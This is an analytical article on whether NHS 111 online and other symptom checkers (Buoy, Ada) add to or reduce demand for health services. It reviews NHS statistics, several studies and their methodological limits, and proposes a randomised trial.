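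If the tool advises 92% of users to get care, visits reach 736 before anyone seeks a second opinion, and the tool's advice accounts for 136 of them. Even if all 80 remaining users sought a second opinion, they would add fewer visits than that. Over-triage therefore adds more visits than distrust in this case, although some of the 136 may have been for needed care that people would otherwise have missed.

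Distrust also lowers *c*. In the third row, second opinions add 60 visits, but 70 are lost because fewer people follow advice to get care. Total visits can therefore fall even when second opinions rise, though some of the people who stayed away may have been ill.

### Where NHS 111 online sends people

In April 2024 people completed 661,987 sessions on NHS 111 online, and 92% of these did not end in self-care advice, according to Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. The share was the same across the 7.8 million triages in NHS England's *111 online 2024/25* (2025). The table compares 2024/25 with 2019 (figures from Digital Health), 2022/23 (NHS England, *111 online 2022/23*, 2024) and 2023/24 (NHS England, *111 online 2023/24*, 2024).

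| Outcome | 2019 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 13% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Primary care | 48% | 41% | 40% | 44% |
| Callback from a clinician | – | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Urgent repeat prescription | – | 6% | 13% | 18% |

In 2024/25 the site sent 11% of users to an emergency or urgent treatment centre, told 9% to call an ambulance and advised 8% to look after themselves. Not all of the 92% who weren't advised self-care might otherwise have visited a doctor, because 18% of users wanted a repeat prescription. Excluding the prescription users raises the self-care share only to 9%.

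The phone service recommends self-care about as rarely as the website does. Of its 17.6 million final recommendations in 2025/26, 9% were for self-care, 43% for primary care and 12% for an ambulance (NHS England, 2026). Both use the same algorithm, so the website's caution is probably not due to the lack of an adviser.

People with trivial problems may never open the site, so a low share of self-care recommendations does not prove over-triage. Only 8.2 million of the 30.5 million sessions that began in 2024/25 led to a triage. Nobody knows how many of the other visitors decided to stay at home.

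### The evaluation of NHS 111 online

The main evaluation of the website's effect on other services is the publicly funded *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021). The health service had hoped the website would take pressure off the phone line. Turner and colleagues tracked the number of calls before and after the website's launch in 18 of the 38 NHS 111 areas.

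For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that advisers triaged rose by 1.3% (uncertainty range from a 0.4% fall to a 2.9% rise). The website may therefore have had no effect on calls, but a large fall is unlikely. Phone staff noticed no change in their workload during the first year.

Recommendations to attend emergency and urgent care rose by between 4.2% and 6.7%, but these figures do not show how many people went. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that the website could create new demand, though they warned that the study had no control group and covered only the early period of the service.

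An evaluation of 111 online found that running both the website and the phone line would cost more than running the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts moved online. The actual share is probably far lower. In a survey from the same evaluation, 21% of online users said they would otherwise have phoned 111. If that still held in 2024/25, the website replaced about 1.6 million calls, or roughly 9% of those the phone line would otherwise have handled.

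### What users would have done without it

Sampson, Knowles and colleagues describe the survey in more detail in *Will online NHS 111 reduce demand for the telephone NHS 111 service?* They compared 3,728 online users with 795 phone users, asking respondents what they would have done if the service had not been available. The table leaves out people who named more than one service.

| Would have | Phone users | Online users |
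|---|---|---|
| Called 999 | 20% | 1% |
| Gone to an emergency department | 26% | 3% |
| Contacted a GP | 29% | 17% |
| Gone to a walk-in, urgent care or minor injuries centre | 18% | 5% |
| Phoned 111 | – | 21% |
| Done something else, such as seeing a dentist or pharmacist | 2% | 11% |
| Contacted no service | 5% | 43% |

The phone line mostly serves people who would have sought care anyway, so it can prevent many visits. The website reaches many people who would have stayed at home, and each one it sends to a clinician adds a visit. Some of these people had good reason to use the website. Staff and users told Sampson and colleagues that it helped people who had communication difficulties or social anxiety, and those who worried about bothering a professional.

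About 57% of online users would have contacted some service without NHS 111 online. In the follow-up survey, 69% said they had contacted a health service within seven days of using it. This looks like 12 extra contacts per 100 users, but the comparison is uncertain because the 57% is based on only 2,037 people. The other 1,691 either named several services or did not answer. If all of them would have contacted a service, the figure would be 77%, and the website would seem to have reduced contacts.

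Online users were also less likely than phone users to say that they had followed the advice in full (67.5% against 88%). If 92% of users are advised to get care and 67.5% of them go, the formula gives 621 visits per 1,000 users, close to the 600 in the example. Demand then stays down mostly because people do not follow the advice, which is poor protection for the health service and bad for anyone who needed care.

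Most of the reasons that 1,169 online users gave for not following the advice suggest fewer visits. Of these users, 27% wanted to see whether their symptoms changed, 26% did not want to waste anyone's time and 18% had got better. Only 15% disagreed with the advice, or about 5% of everyone who answered the question.

The study also has some direct evidence of second opinions. One member of the phone staff described people who completed the online questions and then rang because "they then want the human contact". Staff also spent extra time triaging online users again because the users had misunderstood questions. A nurse gave the example of someone who reported very bad chest pain but spoke fluently and without gasping. A second opinion like this takes a nurse's time but may avoid an ambulance journey.

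Turnbull and colleagues found that people who had used NHS 111 online were more likely to have also used other urgent services, especially the NHS 111 phone line. They concluded that the website may not reduce demand. But people who are ill more often would use every service more, so the link does not show that the website caused the other contacts.

### Whether callers follow the advice

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) instead linked records of 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to records of visits to major emergency departments within 48 hours.

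| Advice on the phone | Went to an emergency department |
|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 69.7% |
| Go to an emergency department | 68.6% |
| Primary or community care | 8.5% |
| Self-care | 18.2% |

Callers in the self-care group were twice as likely to go to hospital as those told to see a GP or another community service. The group includes people who abandoned the call before getting any advice, so the difference is weaker evidence that callers wanted a second opinion than it seems. Half of those who went arrived within about an hour of the call, so some may have hung up and gone straight to hospital.

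Many people who went to hospital after being advised to look after themselves or see primary care did need hospital care. Hospitals admitted 37% of them, and only 12% had no test, treatment or referral that needed an emergency department. Some of those who needed hospital care had probably got worse since the call, and others had received the wrong advice.

The records also show that about 75,700 callers did not go to an emergency department when told to, compared with about 101,400 in the self-care group who went. A service that counts only unadvised visits will overestimate how much non-adherence adds to its workload.

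In 2024/25, NHS 111 online told 594,700 people to look after themselves. If 18% of them had gone to hospital, that would be about 108,000 visits. In the same year, the website directed 5 million people to primary care, emergency treatment or an ambulance. If 67.5% of them followed the advice, 3.4 million people sought care. Even if everyone told to look after themselves had seen a clinician, they would have been a small part of the total. The most important missing number is how many of the 3.4 million would have sought care anyway.

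### When primary care cannot see people in time

Advice to see a GP soon is useful only if a GP is available. In *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (2024), Pilbery, Smith and colleagues followed 56,102 phone calls from the Bradford area in 2021 that ended with a referral to primary care, and searched the records for each caller's next contact with the health service in the following 72 hours.

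Primary care was the first contact for 47.6% of callers. Another 13.7% used some other service first, half of them an emergency department, and the remaining 38.8% had no recorded contact. Of the callers who contacted primary care first, 42% did so later than the triage had specified. Among those in this group who should have made contact within an hour, only 37% did.

The records do not show whether these people recovered, gave up or could not get an appointment. The study covers a period of Covid restrictions, and its data do not include visits to pharmacists. But it shows why few visits after triage can be a bad sign. If a practice has no appointments left, fewer people follow the advice, and a symptom checker seems to add less demand than it does.

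In *Modelling NHS England 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2023), the same team then simulated what would happen if every one of these callers got a timely primary care contact. They used probabilities from the Bradford records to model callers' paths through the health service, and simulated a full year 100 times.

| Contacts in a simulated year | Current service | Timely primary care for all |
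|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 39,283 | 77,030 |
| Emergency department | 9,337 | 8,228 |
| 999 calls | 2,042 | 1,593 |
| Further 111 calls | 4,789 | 3,074 |

In the model, primary care contacts nearly doubled, while emergency department visits fell by 12%. That is about 34 extra primary care contacts for each emergency visit avoided, so savings from fewer emergency visits are unlikely to cover the cost of the extra GP appointments. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives the decrease in emergency visits as 88.1%, which is the new total as a share of the old one.

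The model also assumes that callers who get a timely appointment would behave like those who got one in 2021. People who currently make no further contact may be less ill, and some would not want the appointment.

### Triage twice at the hospital door

A symptom checker can increase staff workload without increasing visits. From late 2020 the NHS 111 First programme encouraged people in England to use NHS 111 before going to an emergency department, and gave an arrival time to those who needed to go. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* (MacLellan, Turnbull and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 27 staff at emergency departments and urgent care centres.

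Hospital triage nurses still assessed everybody on arrival because staff did not trust the algorithm enough to skip their own assessment. People with a booked time joined the same queue as everyone else, and some were angry because they had expected to see a doctor at that time. Some sites also asked people who had already arrived to complete the online questions, and staff sometimes let them in even when the website advised them to speak to a GP.

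In a 2021 survey of emergency physicians cited by MacLellan and colleagues, 50.7% thought NHS 111 and similar phone-first services had increased demand in their department, and 3.6% thought they had reduced it. Emergency physicians see the patients NHS 111 sends to them but not those who stay at home, so their impression is likely to be too negative.

### Buoy users who planned less urgent care

Some studies suggest the opposite. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans*, analysed 158,083 uses of Buoy in 2018 (12% of all uses) in which people stated their plans both before and after the interview. The researchers worked at the Medical College of Wisconsin and used Buoy's own data.

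After people used the symptom checker Buoy, the share who were unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%. Among those with a definite plan both before and after, 32% switched to less urgent care, 65% kept the same level and 4% switched to more urgent care. If people acted on these plans, Buoy would have considerably reduced the load on health services.

However, users could choose self-treatment or "watch and wait" only after the interview. Those who already meant to stay at home had to choose a visit or "uncertain" beforehand, and could then appear to have dropped a visit. For the same reason, the study could hardly detect people whom Buoy had persuaded to see a doctor instead of staying at home. Both problems make Buoy look better at reducing demand.

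Winn and colleagues did not measure what anyone did next. They recommended linking the use of such tools to health records.

### What patients in Portugal did next

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, studied Ada inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Participants were asked both before and after using Ada what they planned to do. The researchers then checked health records for visits to CUF within 14 days and emailed participants who had none.

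The study enrolled 1,470 adults and has follow-up data on what 721 of them did. The table covers the 717 of these who had also stated a plan at the start.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

The clearest change was a shift from specialist visits to primary care, which could save money and free specialists for other patients. Cotte and colleagues also report that 37 of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit chose something else. Doctors reviewed 29 of those cases and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care.

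People planned 96 emergency visits but made 152, including 93 by people who had not planned one. Cotte and colleagues nevertheless write of reduced emergency visits in their discussion. Reviewers considered 95 emergency visits appropriate, 54 of them by people who had not at first intended to go.

It is unclear from the study whether Ada reduced the number of people who saw a clinician. Before using it, 569 people planned to see one and 93 were unsure; afterwards, 668 did. The study may have missed people who didn't seek care, because participants had to share their report with a CUF doctor and those who stayed at home were harder to trace. Many of the 749 people whose behaviour is unknown may have recovered without care.

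A panel of CUF physicians also judged that the type of care became more appropriate. In the non-emergency cases they could judge, 29.8% of the original plans were appropriate, compared with 64.4% of the visits. Little of this improvement came when people read Ada's report. In a slightly smaller group, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% before reading it to 35.3% afterwards. The app then showed links for booking a video consultation or a same-day appointment, and these links may have influenced people more than the advice did.

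Ada's developer and CUF designed these options together, and Cotte also led the Marburg study of Ada. The German research ministry funded the Portuguese study. A private network with quick appointments is very different from a public system where patients compete for them at 8am. The lack of a control group is the largest problem, since people's plans often change over two weeks as they get better or worse.

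### App use and GP visits in Germany

Wetzel, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *'Better see a doctor?'*, surveyed 850 people in Germany in 2020 and 2021. They found no significant link between using a symptom checker app and the number of GP visits (P = 0.23).

Only 64 of the respondents had ever used an app. About 38% of these users saw their GP at least every three months, compared with 45% of people who had never heard of the apps and 36% of those who had heard of them but not used them. With so few users, the true figure for them could be from about 26% to 50%. The users were also younger, and respondents were not asked whether their GP visits were related to the app. The results are therefore consistent with either a moderate increase or a moderate decrease in GP visits.

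### Why before-and-after figures mislead

A health service can easily count contacts before and after it introduces a symptom checker, but the difference will also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

Online requests to GP practices in England rose from 4.4 million in September 2024 to 6.5 million a year later, according to Healthcare Management's *Millions more using online GP consultation requests*. On 1 October 2025 practices had to start keeping their online forms open throughout working hours, and patients sent 8.3 million requests that month. A practice that introduced a symptom checker in the same week as the rule took effect could have mistaken the effect of the rule for that of the tool.

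Changes to the website affect the figures too. NHS England's *111 online publication data quality statement* (2026) reports that the NHS App began showing links to emergency prescriptions more prominently in spring 2026, and that use of that part of NHS 111 online rose markedly. Monthly figures from NHS Pathways (2026) show 792,004 completed online journeys in May 2026, about 20% more than in April 2024, but this does not mean that 20% more people were ill or needed advice. Clinician callbacks fell by more than two-thirds between 2022/23 and 2024/25, partly because NHS England changed where the software sent people with suspected Covid-19.

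Some data are also missing. NHS England withdrew its figures for June 2026 and did not publish July's because a fault had caused the permanent loss of some records (*NHS 111 online statistics*, 2026). About 17% of sessions include more than one attempt, but even complete figures keep only the last outcome of each session in a month, so someone who repeats the questions until the advice changes appears once, with the final outcome.

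National trends are just as hard to interpret. In 2025/26, visits to emergency departments, minor injuries units and walk-in centres rose by 2% and calls to 111 fell by 1%, according to Wessex LMCs' *An average day in NHS England* (2026). The 111 website may have replaced some calls and sent more people to hospital, or an ageing population may have needed more care while some callers gave up on the phone line.

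Following the same people over time does not solve the problem. People tend to use a symptom checker when they feel worst, and many then recover whatever they do. Researchers who compare people's plans with their later behaviour will therefore credit the tool with preventing visits that recovery made unnecessary, or, if the illness gets worse, with causing visits that people would have made anyway.

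### A comparison that could show added demand

Researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did not use the tool over the same period. One option is to compare areas that introduce a service with areas that have not yet done so. Knowles, O'Cathain and colleagues (2016) used a controlled before-and-after design to study the 111 phone line in *Effect of a national urgent care telephone triage service on population perceptions*, but they measured what the public thought of urgent care rather than how often people used it.

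People who ring 111 and hang up before speaking to an adviser could form another comparison group, because their later hospital visits could suggest what callers do without advice. Nearly 3.7 million callers hung up this way in 2022, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*. However, they may be less ill than those who wait, or so ill that they call 999 instead.

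The official *NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey for October 2025 to March 2026 inclusive* (2026) covers what callers say they would have done without the service. This is easy to ask, but callers are guessing about a situation that did not happen, and speaking to an adviser may already have changed how they see their symptoms.

A randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence. The rollout of My NHS GP is due to start with 200,000 patients in London, so NHS England could randomly choose which practices get the tool first and compare them with those still waiting. It could also randomise individual patients, showing the symptom checker to half of those who open the NHS App with a new symptom and the usual booking form to the other half.

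The researchers would then count every contact with a GP, pharmacist, 111, 999 or hospital over the next few weeks, separately for each level of advice. If 600 of every 1,000 people in the control group saw a clinician, a trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 640. A trial that randomised whole practices would need more people, because patients at the same practice tend to behave alike. Researchers could link NHS App users to their health records because patients log in to the app.
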